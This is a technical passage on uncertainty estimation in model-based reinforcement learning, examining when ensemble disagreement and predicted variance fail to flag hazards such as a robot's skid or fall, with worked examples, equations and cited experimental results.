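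One test of this used a simple task built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by another 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even at the end of training, while disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a simulated maze, the disagreement method did about as well as a method based on prediction error, and better when the maze contained a television whose channel the agent could change. It also did better in versions of Atari games that randomly repeated the agent's previous action half the time.

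Other work found or assumed the same pattern. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) measured disagreement between whole predicted distributions, not just their means. They argue that random noise leaves every model equally unsure but doesn't make them disagree. When they added a state with random transitions to a chain of 50 states, their agent took longer but still explored the chain. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an ensemble of probabilistic networks on data with a noisy region in the middle. Total predicted uncertainty rose sharply there, but the epistemic part stayed low because the data were ample. The exploration benchmark *URLB* (2021) lists this resistance to noise as an advantage of disagreement, provided the agent has explored the random transitions thoroughly.

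That condition can take a long time to meet. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, gave agents a simulated car in a valley and measured how much of the state space they visited. Agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement covered 91% of it, the most of any method. After the researchers added an action that froze the car and returned a random observation, coverage fell to 61%. Their own method, which rewards improvement in the model's predictions, fell only from 77% to 67%.

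The worked example suggests why the disagreement fades slowly. The spread of the means is the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by √n, so an outcome with ten times the standard deviation needs a hundred times as many tries to reach the same spread. The turn at the top of the steps needed 10,000 tries to reach the spread that a harmless turn reached after 100.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* that disagreement can persist even on pure noise, because ensemble members may never converge on a single model when the thing to be predicted is complex. In their simulated room, an agent chose which moving objects to watch, including some that moved at random. It learned better models when rewarded for recent learning progress than when rewarded for disagreement.

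If disagreement persisted in this way, a robot would keep getting warnings about the known hazard at the top of the steps. It would also get them for blowing leaves, flickering lights and other harmless sources of randomness, so the engineers would probably have to raise the threshold.

None of these experiments tests a rare accident. The random digits, for instance, are all common, so they correspond to the case of 100 falls, not none or one. The argument for those two cases rests on the arithmetic of resampling.

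### Unvisited regions and small pockets

Disagreement is more likely to flag an unvisited region, such as the wooden jetty, because the members tend to disagree far from their data. The formula for the spread does not apply there because the log contains no tries to average.

Ensemble members can still agree by accident. In an example from Osband and colleagues, every observed reward is zero, so all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The size of the disagreement is also hard to interpret. Young shows that, in ensembles that fit their training data exactly, the spread at a new point comes from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale regardless of how much is unknown. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), unfamiliar actions raised prediction error 2.6-fold but disagreement only 1.2-fold.

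Small pockets should produce the clearest signal, at least for a short time. Suppose the log contains one skid on the three loose bricks, where the robot always skids by 10 units. Again as an idealisation, members whose resamples include that skid predict 10 units there, and the others predict 0, as on the firm paving nearby. The spread of the means is then about 4.8 units. A single random fall at the top of the steps produced a spread of only 0.1, because each member averaged it with 99 uneventful turns.

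Disagreement fades quickly here too. The chance that five members split is about 89% with one recorded skid, 52% with two and 23% with three. But this time the fading does no harm, because the members come to agree that the robot will skid. A planner that heavily penalizes skids will then avoid the bricks without relying on disagreement.

Shyam and colleagues expect something similar for any part of the environment that is hard to learn. Depeweg and colleagues found some evidence for this in the wet-chicken task, where epistemic uncertainty was highest beside the abrupt reset. They used that uncertainty to choose new training data over 150 rounds. Their model then scored 1.18 for log-likelihood on test data (higher is better), compared with 0.57 when they chose data by total uncertainty. On a simpler task with two-peaked noise and no abrupt change, the two methods did about equally well.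 Their model was a Bayesian network, so the result is more direct evidence for epistemic uncertainty than for ensembles.

All of this requires at least one skid in the log. If the robot has driven all around the three bricks but never turned on them, every member is likely to treat them as more of the same paving, and their predictions will agree there as closely as they do on firm ground.

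## How likelihood training can write off hard transitions as noise

That example assumed that any member whose data included a skid on the loose bricks learned to predict it exactly. A real network may need many training steps to learn such an abrupt change. It can reduce the negative log-likelihood more easily by continuing to predict that the robot will stay on course and raising its predicted variance until the skid is no longer improbable under its prediction. The ensemble then classifies the skid as noise, even though it is fully predictable from the robot's position.

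### Why poorly fitted points lose weight

Halving the loss from the PETS section does not move its minimum and makes the derivatives tidier:

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

Training adjusts the predicted mean μ and variance σ² in whichever direction lowers L. The size of each adjustment depends on the derivatives

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴).

The gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. The gradient with respect to the variance is zero when the variance equals the squared error. Once the variance reaches that value, the gradient for the mean has size |y − μ| / (y − μ)² = 1/|y − μ|, so a larger error produces a weaker correction. With an ordinary squared-error loss, ½(y − μ)², the size of the gradient equals the error, so the correction grows with the error.

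Suppose an ensemble member's prediction for a turn on firm paving is off by 0.1 units, with a predicted variance of 0.01. On loose bricks the robot always skids by 10 units, but the member predicts 0, with a variance of 100. In likelihood training, the size of the gradient on the predicted mean is the error divided by the variance, which is 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the paving and 10/100 = 0.1 for the skid. The skid therefore has a hundredth of the paving's influence on the mean. Under squared error it would have 100 times the paving's influence, because the gradient would be proportional to the error alone.

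If the errors on the paving are random, their pushes mostly cancel. But the network uses the same weights for both places, so learning the skid may disturb its paving predictions. Shifting one paving prediction by 0.001 units creates an opposing push of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, as strong as the whole push from the skid. The log also contains far more turns on paving.

Once the member raises its variance, it also can't reduce its loss much further by learning to predict the skid. If it initially makes the same prediction for the bricks as for paving, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, its loss on the skid is about 4,998. Raising the variance to 100 cuts this to 2.8. Learning to predict the skid as accurately as the paving would cut it further, to −1.8. Raising the variance therefore accounts for 99.9% of the total reduction, without making the predicted position any more accurate.

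### The sine-wave experiment

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can stop a network from learning a simple curve. The training data were 1,000 evenly spaced points from a sine wave with 12 full cycles, an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Within 100,000 updates, a network trained with squared error fitted the curve as well as the noise allowed. The same kind of network trained with the NLL still fitted it poorly after 10 million updates.

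The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised its predicted variance to cover the wave. Because the crests lie above this line and the troughs below it, their effects on the predicted mean cancel until the network can treat them differently. The network then began to fit the wave from the left. As the errors there shrank, so did the predicted variance, which gave those points more weight in training and the rest of the wave relatively less.

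Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a sampling effect. For the mean, training with the NLL is equivalent to training with squared error on data sampled in proportion to 1/σ². Uniform sampling would give each of the 1,000 points a probability of 10⁻³, but in the poorly fitted part of the wave the effective probability fell to about 10⁻⁵.

Those points were hard to fit but not rare. A hazard that is both would have even less influence on training. With the variances in the brick example, a skid that makes up one in 1,000 transitions would have about as much influence as one that makes up one in 10 million.

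The failure persisted across random seeds and several optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights. In the optimiser tests, the typical error never fell below 0.1, ten times the noise. Larger networks and higher learning rates tended to help, but most of the combinations tested did not reach a reasonable fit.

### Ignored interactions in robot data

Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern in dynamics models. In their simpler task, ObjectSlide, an agent moves along a line and can slide an object towards a target. They trained a model to predict how far the object will move in the next step, using 60,000 transitions from an agent that acted at random.

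Trained with the NLL, the model predicted easy transitions very accurately but made large errors on a long tail of difficult ones, to which it assigned high uncertainty. The researchers examined these ignored transitions and found that they were "the most important data points to model correctly", because they captured non-trivial physical interactions. None of them was an accident, but collisions and skids are, like them, brief interactions that interrupt simpler motion.

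The second task used 840,000 recorded transitions from a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and moves it. The researchers compared the weight that negative log-likelihood (NLL) gave each point with the weight the point would get if its variance matched the squared error of a model trained with squared error. NLL gave some points far less weight, so little that training effectively never sampled them.

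### Restoring weight with β-NLL

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, *β-NLL*, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β = [σ^(2β)] × ((y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²).

Training treats the factor in square brackets as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing it. The derivative for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). At β = 0, this is the derivative of the ordinary NLL. At β = 1, the variance cancels and the mean learns exactly as it would with squared error, but the network still learns a variance. At β = 0.5, the derivative is the error divided by the standard deviation, so the paving and the skid in the example would both have derivatives of size 1.

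The researchers tried 96 network configurations for each loss and retrained the best one with five random seeds. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, lower is better) and the log-likelihood on test data (higher is better). The Student's t method replaces the Gaussian with a distribution that allows for uncertainty about the variance.

| Training loss | ObjectSlide: error | ObjectSlide: log-likelihood | Robot arm: error | Robot arm: log-likelihood |
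|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | – | 0.00103 | – |
| Student's t | 0.0155 | 11.30 | 0.00117 | 30.44 |

Changing β from 0 to 0.5 cut the error by two thirds on ObjectSlide and by about 40% on the robot arm. The change adds almost no computation, but Student's t gave better likelihoods on both tasks. In a comparison on 12 standard regression datasets, plain squared error gave the most accurate means, or statistically tied for the most accurate, on all 12, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the NLL.

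β-NLL also gives up some of a useful property of the NLL. Lowering the weight of unpredictable points stops a network from wasting effort on real noise or faulty sensor readings. A single recorded skid looks much like a faulty reading, and the loss has no information that could separate them. Engineers therefore have to choose β according to whether they expect large errors to come mainly from noise or from physics that is hard to learn.

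### What happens to disagreement

The members of a probabilistic ensemble normally use the same loss and type of network, and they train on largely overlapping data. If all five members predict a mean of 0 and a variance of 100 for the bricks, the variance of their means is 0, and the split described earlier assigns the total variance of 100 to noise. The members could agree in this way even if the log contained 50 skids on those bricks, all with the same outcome.

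Chance differences between members could prevent this. If two members learned the skid and three treated it as noise, their means would differ widely and the alarm would work.

The evidence suggests that ensemble members often fail in the same places. *Position* trained ten networks on a curve that oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left and was simple but noisy on the right. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, predicted far too much noise there and showed little disagreement. The paper attributes the poor fit to regularisation, which keeps networks from overfitting, rather than to how the NLL weights points.

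*JUCAL* (2026) argues that ensembles stop treating a poor fit as noise when their models are expressive enough. Tests by Alamri and colleagues are consistent with this, since wider networks removed the excess uncertainty. But extra capacity helps only if training makes use of it. The network in the sine-wave experiment was expressive enough to fit the curve, and did so when trained with squared error, but not when trained with likelihood.

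### Is a high predicted variance still a warning?

A defender of the method could reply that the label hardly matters, because the ensemble still assigns high total uncertainty to the bricks and a cautious system can respond to that whether or not the cause is noise.

This works if the member raises its variance only on the bricks. Suppose the water begins 5 units to the side, and the robot always skids 10 units towards it. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 gives a 31% chance of ending up in the water, well below the true 100%. But about six of PETS's 20 particles would still land there, and a reasonable penalty would steer the planner away. The variance would affect the plan through these particles, even though PETS never uses it directly.

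The reply fails if the member cannot distinguish the bricks from the paving around them. If one turn in 100 at that corner touches the bricks, the member may spread the variance over the whole corner and predict a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, the same as for the turn at the top of the steps. The predicted chance of reaching the water would again be about 5 in 10 million, even though the accident is predictable this time.

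Whether a system detects the hazard also depends on which model output it uses. The noise penalties in *Mind the Uncertainty* and MOPO would respond if the predicted variance rose only on the bricks, but MOReL's disagreement threshold would not. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its ensemble with the ordinary NLL, then separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty to keep rollouts where the model is sufficiently certain. If the ensemble members agree in treating a hazard as noise, a filter based on epistemic uncertainty could classify it as well understood.

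Mislabeling hard transitions as noise can cause problems even for a system that avoids the bricks. If engineers collect new data where disagreement is high, they will have no reason to record more turns at the bricks, where disagreement is low.

### Variances far from the data

The predicted variance may be meaningless in places the robot has never visited. Chua and colleagues warn that it can take arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs, because the loss evaluates it only at the training points. In their experiments, it occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity.

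Networks can easily produce such extreme variances because they usually output the logarithm of the variance, and the software takes the exponential to make it positive. Raising that output from −4.6 to 4.6 increases the variance from about 0.01 to 100, a factor of about 10,000.

Chua and colleagues limit the logarithm with an upper and a lower bound:

v′ = v_max − softplus(v_max − v)

v″ = v_min + softplus(v′ − v_min),

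where v is the network's output and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of "x if positive, otherwise zero". Well inside the bounds, the output barely changes, while extreme values level off near a bound. A small penalty in the loss discourages the bounds from spreading beyond the range of variances found on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly.

The bounds prevent absurd variances, but the permitted range must still include 100 if a member has treated a skid as noise by predicting that variance. On the unvisited jetty, the member could predict any variance in the range, including the low one it learned for firm paving, so low predicted noise there is not evidence of safety.

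### Newer ways to fit the mean and variance

No single method has replaced β-NLL. *Halo* (2026) uses it to forecast time series, and *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric data, includes it as a standard comparison. *CAAL* also includes the *faithful* method, which Stirn and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method trains the mean with squared error and prevents the variance loss from changing the mean or the layers that the two outputs share. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) tested NLL, β-NLL and the faithful method on five regression datasets and found that all three had similar calibration (how closely predicted uncertainties match actual errors).

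Large networks can also make the opposite error and predict too little variance. A network with enough capacity to match every logged value exactly can keep lowering the NLL by shrinking its variance towards zero. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) and *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) address this with regularisation. The 2023 paper penalises large weights separately in the parts of the model that predict the mean and the variance.

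The strongest evidence against the account by Seitzer and colleagues comes from *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026), in which Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues compared the NLL, β-NLL, the faithful method and others on molecules, photographs of faces, house prices and songs. When they trained each network until its mean stopped improving, the methods reached similar accuracy, and training with the NLL mostly did not get stuck. The variances learned with the NLL often shrank to almost zero but still ranked the cases correctly, and multiplying them by a constant restored the scale. Without this correction, a fixed alarm threshold could fail even if the ranking is good.

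Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when validation likelihood peaked, before the mean had converged. This could explain part of the dynamics results, because Seitzer and colleagues selected those models by validation likelihood. It explains the sine wave result less convincingly, because the fit was still poor after 10 million updates. Jordahn and colleagues also report average accuracy, which would barely change if a model ignored one transition in 10,000.

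In *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the NLL gives rare examples the weakest learning signal because they tend to have the largest errors. Their method trains the variance separately and uses it to increase an example's weight in the loss for the mean. Rare outcomes get additional weight. In a test of estimating people's ages from photographs, the average error for ages with fewer than 20 training examples was 13.4 years with squared error and 10.8 with the new pair of losses. Adding a training term that compares examples with one another reduced it to 9.9. The full method was slightly worse on common ages, at 7.0 years compared with 6.7. Since the baseline was squared error, the gain came from emphasising rare examples and not simply from avoiding the NLL. This emphasis would also give more weight to data from a rare sensor fault.

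Jordahn and colleagues propose training the mean first, then freezing it and fitting the variance on data held back from training. The variance then can't reduce how much the mean learns from hard points. This method usually matched or beat the others on likelihood, although β-NLL did better on house prices. In one test, 200 held-back examples were enough. But a set that small, like the held-out transitions MOPO uses to select ensemble members, would usually contain no rare hazards, and the variance would then reflect only harmless steps.

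## Why ensemble members can agree and all be wrong

When all the members fit a recorded skid as noise, their predicted variance still rises. A hazard missing from the log produces no training errors, so the members can all make the same wrong prediction there and predict little noise. In that case, neither the disagreement between members nor their predicted noise indicates the hazard.

### What members share

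*Position* distinguishes procedural uncertainty, the spread caused by random starting weights and the order of the training examples, from data uncertainty, which arises because the engineers happened to collect one log and not another. If every member trains on the full log, their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty. The resampling in PETS also approximates data uncertainty, but no resample can contain data from places the robot never visited.

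The members normally have everything else in common, including the log, the input features, the architecture and the loss. If one of these causes an error, every member makes it. For squared error, averaged over many possible logs and training runs,

expected error = noise + (true mean − average prediction)² + variance of predictions.

Disagreement estimates the last term. The middle term is the squared *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over all those runs. Nobody can calculate it without knowing the true mean, so agreement shows only that the training procedure gives a stable answer.

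Agreement does not guarantee that a model is reliable, even if the model has enough capacity, as the smoothed-over oscillations in *Position* showed. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers usually take agreement as a sign of reliability, assuming that the model has enough capacity. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that the spread of predictions cannot encode bias even when a model's epistemic uncertainty is well calibrated, but concludes that such a model can still deserve trust locally. However, checking its calibration on a hazard requires recorded outcomes of that hazard, which a log without the hazard does not contain.

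### A smooth guess across an edge

Suppose the patrol robot has driven all over a terrace, up to 10 metres from the building. The paving slopes down by 1 cm per metre. At 10.2 metres the terrace ends in a drop of 150 cm, and nothing in the model's inputs shows the edge.

Five members might predict the robot's height at 10.5 metres as −10.4, −10.5, −10.5, −10.5 and −10.6 cm, because networks trained on a gentle slope tend to continue it. The true height is about −160 cm. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.06 cm, so the error is more than 2,000 times the disagreement. The predicted noise would probably be low too, as it was on the rest of the paving.

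More driving on the terrace would weaken the warning, because the members would fit the slope more exactly and agree more closely, but the new data would contain nothing about the edge. Young proves an extreme version of this for networks that learn from many datasets how to make predictions from a new one. Their disagreement can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In an experiment, the ensemble's estimate of this uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude although the true value had not changed.

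Further beyond the edge, the members' predictions would gradually drift apart. For ensembles that fit their data exactly, Young gives the variance at a new input x⋆ as

α² ‖P_N x⋆‖²,

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and the second factor measures the part of x⋆ that the training inputs do not cover. Both factors would be the same if the terrace continued for another hundred metres. An alarm based on this variance might sound at 15 metres, but the robot falls at 10.2.

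### Kirsch's ensembles of ensembles

The terrace members agree because of what they learned. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes another way disagreement can shrink, which he calls *epistemic uncertainty collapse*. He begins with a case that is easy to calculate, in which he splits a large ensemble into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures disagreement only between the group averages.

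As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all possible training runs, so the groups converge on the same prediction. If individual members' predictions for the wooden jetty have a variance of 8, as in the earlier example, the averages of independent groups of 64 members have a variance of 8/64 = 0.125. The other 7.875 is variance within the groups, which comparing group averages cannot detect.

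Kirsch demonstrated this on a toy regression problem with four noisy points from a sine curve. He built ten groups of small networks and increased each group from 1 to 64 networks. Disagreement between the groups fell steadily, even in regions far from the data. Ten random forests, each an average of many decision trees, showed the same pattern as he added trees.

He then tested whether disagreement among image classifiers could pick out pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data. He used 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. (A figure caption calls the classifiers ResNet-50 models, but the text and appendix describe Wide-ResNet-28-1.) He grouped them in several ways, from 24 single models to two groups of 12. Larger groups disagreed less, and the AUROC fell modestly. Kirsch considers the fall large enough to separate a state-of-the-art detector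 from a basic one.

An engineer can avoid this loss by comparing individual members instead of group averages, but that would not help if each member were already an average of many parts. Kirsch's *implicit ensembling* hypothesis is that each wide network itself behaves like an ensemble, because its layers combine the outputs of many units.

### Lower disagreement, slightly better detection

To test the effect of width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, widening the networks in steps up to 128 times the original width. The unfamiliar inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. He measured disagreement as *mutual information*, which is zero when all members give the same class probabilities.

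| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement halved on clothing but fell to a quarter of its original level on digits. The wider ensembles therefore separated clothing from digits slightly better, even though the gap in average disagreement shrank from 0.188 to 0.100.

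A fixed threshold would hide this improvement. With the narrowest networks, a typical piece of clothing scores 0.228, which would set off an alarm set at 0.15. With the widest networks, the typical score would be 0.110 and the alarm would stay silent. Engineers could avoid this by setting the threshold at the level that, say, 1% of ordinary held-out steps exceed, and recalculating it whenever they change the networks.

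Recalibration works only if the ranking is preserved, as it was here. The ranking was not fully preserved in the test with 24 classifiers. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 were significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

The evidence that wide networks average internally is weaker than the evidence that disagreement falls as networks widen. Kirsch trained masks to select ten different sub-networks from one wide MNIST network. The sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But those full-width networks already disagreed less than narrower ones, so the masks did not recover the disagreement lost through widening. The training also rewarded the masks for being different. Kirsch says the result is consistent with his hypothesis but does not prove it.

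### Do infinitely wide networks all agree?

Kirsch suggests a link with *neural tangent kernel* theory, which describes how very wide networks learn. He writes that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, so they never disagree, but one of the papers he cites for the theory contradicts this claim.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that, after training with squared error, an infinitely wide network's prediction has two parts:

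f(x) = μ(x) + γ(x), with γ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X).

X stands for the training inputs, and f₀ is the random function the network computes before training. Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on one input changes the prediction at another. All members share the same μ, but each has its own f₀ and therefore its own γ.

At a training input, the two terms of γ cancel, so all members agree. Close to the data, the terms nearly cancel. Further away, training has less influence on the prediction and much of the random starting function remains. The members' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution whose variance is generally above zero away from the data. Lee and colleagues found that this formula also described the spread in ensembles of finite networks. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses the same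 decomposition and identifies γ as the source of the ensemble's uncertainty.

Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the randomness of the starting function from the randomness of the kernel in a finite network. The part of the ensemble's spread that comes from the kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/width, while the part from the starting function remains. The MNIST results seem closer to this pattern than to a complete collapse, because disagreement on clothing stayed at about 0.11 from 32 to 128 times the original width. The comparison is loose, since the theory assumes squared error and Kirsch trained classifiers.

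Kirsch's remark fits a different way of widening networks, in which the starting weights and learning rates are scaled so that even infinitely wide networks keep learning new internal features, unlike in the limit that Lee and colleagues study. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derive that the variance between such networks falls as 1/width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, observed this in practice. On a simple image task, networks with only 128 channels per layer behaved almost like infinitely wide ones, and wide networks agreed on individual test images. On a language task, this required widths of around 4,000. Their clearest results come from training that never repeats an example, whereas a dynamics model usually makes many passes over its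 log.

So the effect of widening a dynamics model depends partly on how the engineers scale its training. The formula for γ contains the training inputs but not the recorded outcomes. In that limit, a log of an abrupt skid and a log of smooth driving through the same positions would therefore produce exactly the same disagreement. Resampling restores some dependence on outcomes.

### Evidence from regression and dynamics models

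Most of Kirsch's evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose among a few labels, while a dynamics model predicts continuous quantities. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles whose members output a mean and a variance, as in PETS, to predict traffic speeds on a road network from measurements at other locations.

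The five-member ensemble's predictions were more accurate than a constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 compared with 16.4. But its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2.39, far worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same mean and variance for every road. A single network scored 2.51, so ensembling barely corrected the overconfidence. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose where there was training data.

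Ensemble members may agree because each layer of a graph network combines information from neighbouring points, which smooths the predictions and pushes separately trained members towards similar answers. Across six other datasets, Vieira and colleagues found that ensembles raised the likelihood of test data by less than 1% in classification and typically by about 5% in regression, compared with about 20% in well-known work on images. The gains were no larger on data that differed from the training set.

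The 2020 paper *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation* tested this directly by training ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 dynamics models with different starting weights on a toy problem with few observations. Members of all three ensembles made nearly the same predictions, even in the region without data, where samples from a Bayesian neural network still differed. Different starting weights are therefore not always enough to make members disagree where data is missing. But the test gives little evidence of how often probabilistic ensembles with resampling collapse to nearly the same predictions. The two PETS members in the sine-curve illustration, for instance, did disagree where the data had a gap.

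### Ways to make members differ

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) lists several ways to make ensembles more diverse, including resampling, different losses, different network architectures and random prior functions. These methods act on different causes of agreement.

*Random prior functions* help when ensemble members agree in an unvisited region only because training gave them similar default predictions. He et al. add a fixed random function to each member, much as Osband et al. do, and prove that this makes predictions more cautious than a standard ensemble's in the infinite-width limit. In experiments with finite networks, their ensembles outperformed standard ones on several out-of-distribution regression and classification tests, with almost no extra computation.

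Random functions would help less at the terrace edge than on the jetty. The edge is only 20 cm beyond the last data, and the trained part of each member largely cancels its random function near the training points, so the random functions would add little disagreement there. They also contain no information about edges, so disagreement would be just as high beside more paving as beside a drop.

*Diversity methods* make ensemble members differ more during training. *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes one that makes the members' functions differ, and not just their weights. In *DNS*, Sheikh, Frisbee and Phielipp (2022) studied ten *critics*, networks that estimate future reward, all trained towards the same target. The critics' estimates became almost identical after about fifteen training steps. At each step, DNS measures how similar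 the critics are and trains only a varied subset of them.

The average of the best rewards over ten runs rose from 2,543 to 3,167 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,414 to 2,802 on a two-legged walker, with less than half the computation. The standard deviations between runs exceeded 1,200, so it is safer to conclude that performance was about the same than that it improved. Sheikh and colleagues measured reward, not the detection of errors. Encouraging diversity can reduce unhelpful agreement, but it can also create disagreement about harmless steps, so engineers have to decide how strongly to encourage it.

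*More members* give a more precise estimate of the existing spread. If predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance with five members and 32% with 20. A larger ensemble is also more likely to include an unusual training run. If one run in ten learns that the loose bricks cause a skid, the chance of including at least one such run is 41% with five members and 88% with 20. If no run learns this, adding members won't reveal the skid.

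Vieira and colleagues found that ten members behaved almost exactly like five, and the toy dynamics ensemble collapsed even with 20. More members can still improve planning. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), larger ensembles earned more reward, mainly when the members predicted distributions. When members predicted a single next state, ensemble size made a significant difference on only one task, catching a ball in a cup. Using an ensemble doubled the reward on that task.

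*Varied architectures* can expose a bias that comes from one type of network. On the road data, Vieira and colleagues tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumed speeds vary smoothly along the roads. Its negative log-likelihood was better than the ensemble's (0.98 versus 2.39, where lower is better), and its uncertainty rose sensibly away from the measurements. The Gaussian process replaced the ensemble instead of joining it, but the test shows how much of the failure came from the networks rather than the data.

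Models with different architectures can still miss the same hazard. On the terrace, a decision tree would repeat the last height in the log, about −10 cm, while the neural networks predicted −10.5 cm. That half-centimetre gap is larger than the disagreement among the networks, but neither type of model predicts a fall. Varying the architecture also cannot help members respond to a quantity that none of their inputs contains. For the terrace, the engineers would do better to add a downward-facing distance sensor and train on places where the ground ends.

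## How well disagreement tracks prediction error in state-based models

The terrace example is an invented worst case. In a simulator, researchers can check any prediction against the true next state, and so measure how often real ensembles fail this way. The tests below use *state-based* models, whose inputs are short lists of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, not camera images.

### Calibration and ranking

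A dynamics model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. If it gives a 90% interval for each next state, about 90% of the true next states should fall inside. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that planning needs calibrated uncertainty estimates. They proposed adding *recalibration* to existing methods, which means adjusting the model's probabilities until they agree with observed frequencies. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, their system matched the performance of the leading method at the time with half as much data.

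A detector needs a good ranking, with bad predictions scoring above good ones. A model can rank predictions well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Multiplying every variance predicted by a calibrated model by 100 keeps the ranking the same but makes the intervals ten times too wide. A model that gives every step the same interval, just wide enough to contain 90% of outcomes, is calibrated on average, but its intervals don't distinguish risky steps from safe ones.

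A model can be calibrated on average and still miss every hazard. Over 10,000 transitions, calibrated 90% intervals miss about 1,000 outcomes, and if 10 of the transitions are hazardous, all 10 can be among the misses. Recalibration would hardly help, because those 10 transitions can change the overall share of outcomes inside the intervals by at most 0.1 percentage points. Applying the same increasing correction to every score also leaves the AUROC unchanged, although it can make a fixed alarm threshold easier to interpret.

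*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) defines calibration much more strictly. For every state and action, a calibrated model must predict a region of possible next states that contains the true one, so a single fall outside the predicted region would violate the definition. The paper describes obtaining such a model as an open problem and uses the set of the ensemble members' mean predictions as a "coarse approximation" of the region. At the terrace edge, that set would miss the true height by about 1.5 metres.

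### Testing scores on unfamiliar data

In 2021, Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty scores on HalfCheetah and the one-legged hopper. Their main measure is the rank correlation (ρ) between a score and the model's error. They call their measures calibration metrics, but rank correlation shows how well a score ranks predictions by error. Because the simulator is deterministic, the error is the squared distance between the predicted and true next state.

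They included the three scores described earlier and two others. *Log-likelihood variance* measures how much the members differ in the log-probability they assign to a next state sampled from one of them. *Leave-one-out divergence* compares the distribution predicted by one random member with the combined distribution of the rest.

In the first test, they trained ensembles on logs from one policy and tested them on logs from other policies on the same simulated machine. The policies ranged from random to expert.

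The second test came closer to what happens when a policy exploits its model. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned model with no uncertainty penalty, then picked the five whose predicted rewards most exceeded their real ones. They generated imagined rollouts with these policies and recorded every score at every step. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to see what would really have happened next.

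| Score | HalfCheetah: other logs | HalfCheetah: replay | Hopper: other logs | Hopper: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference of means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

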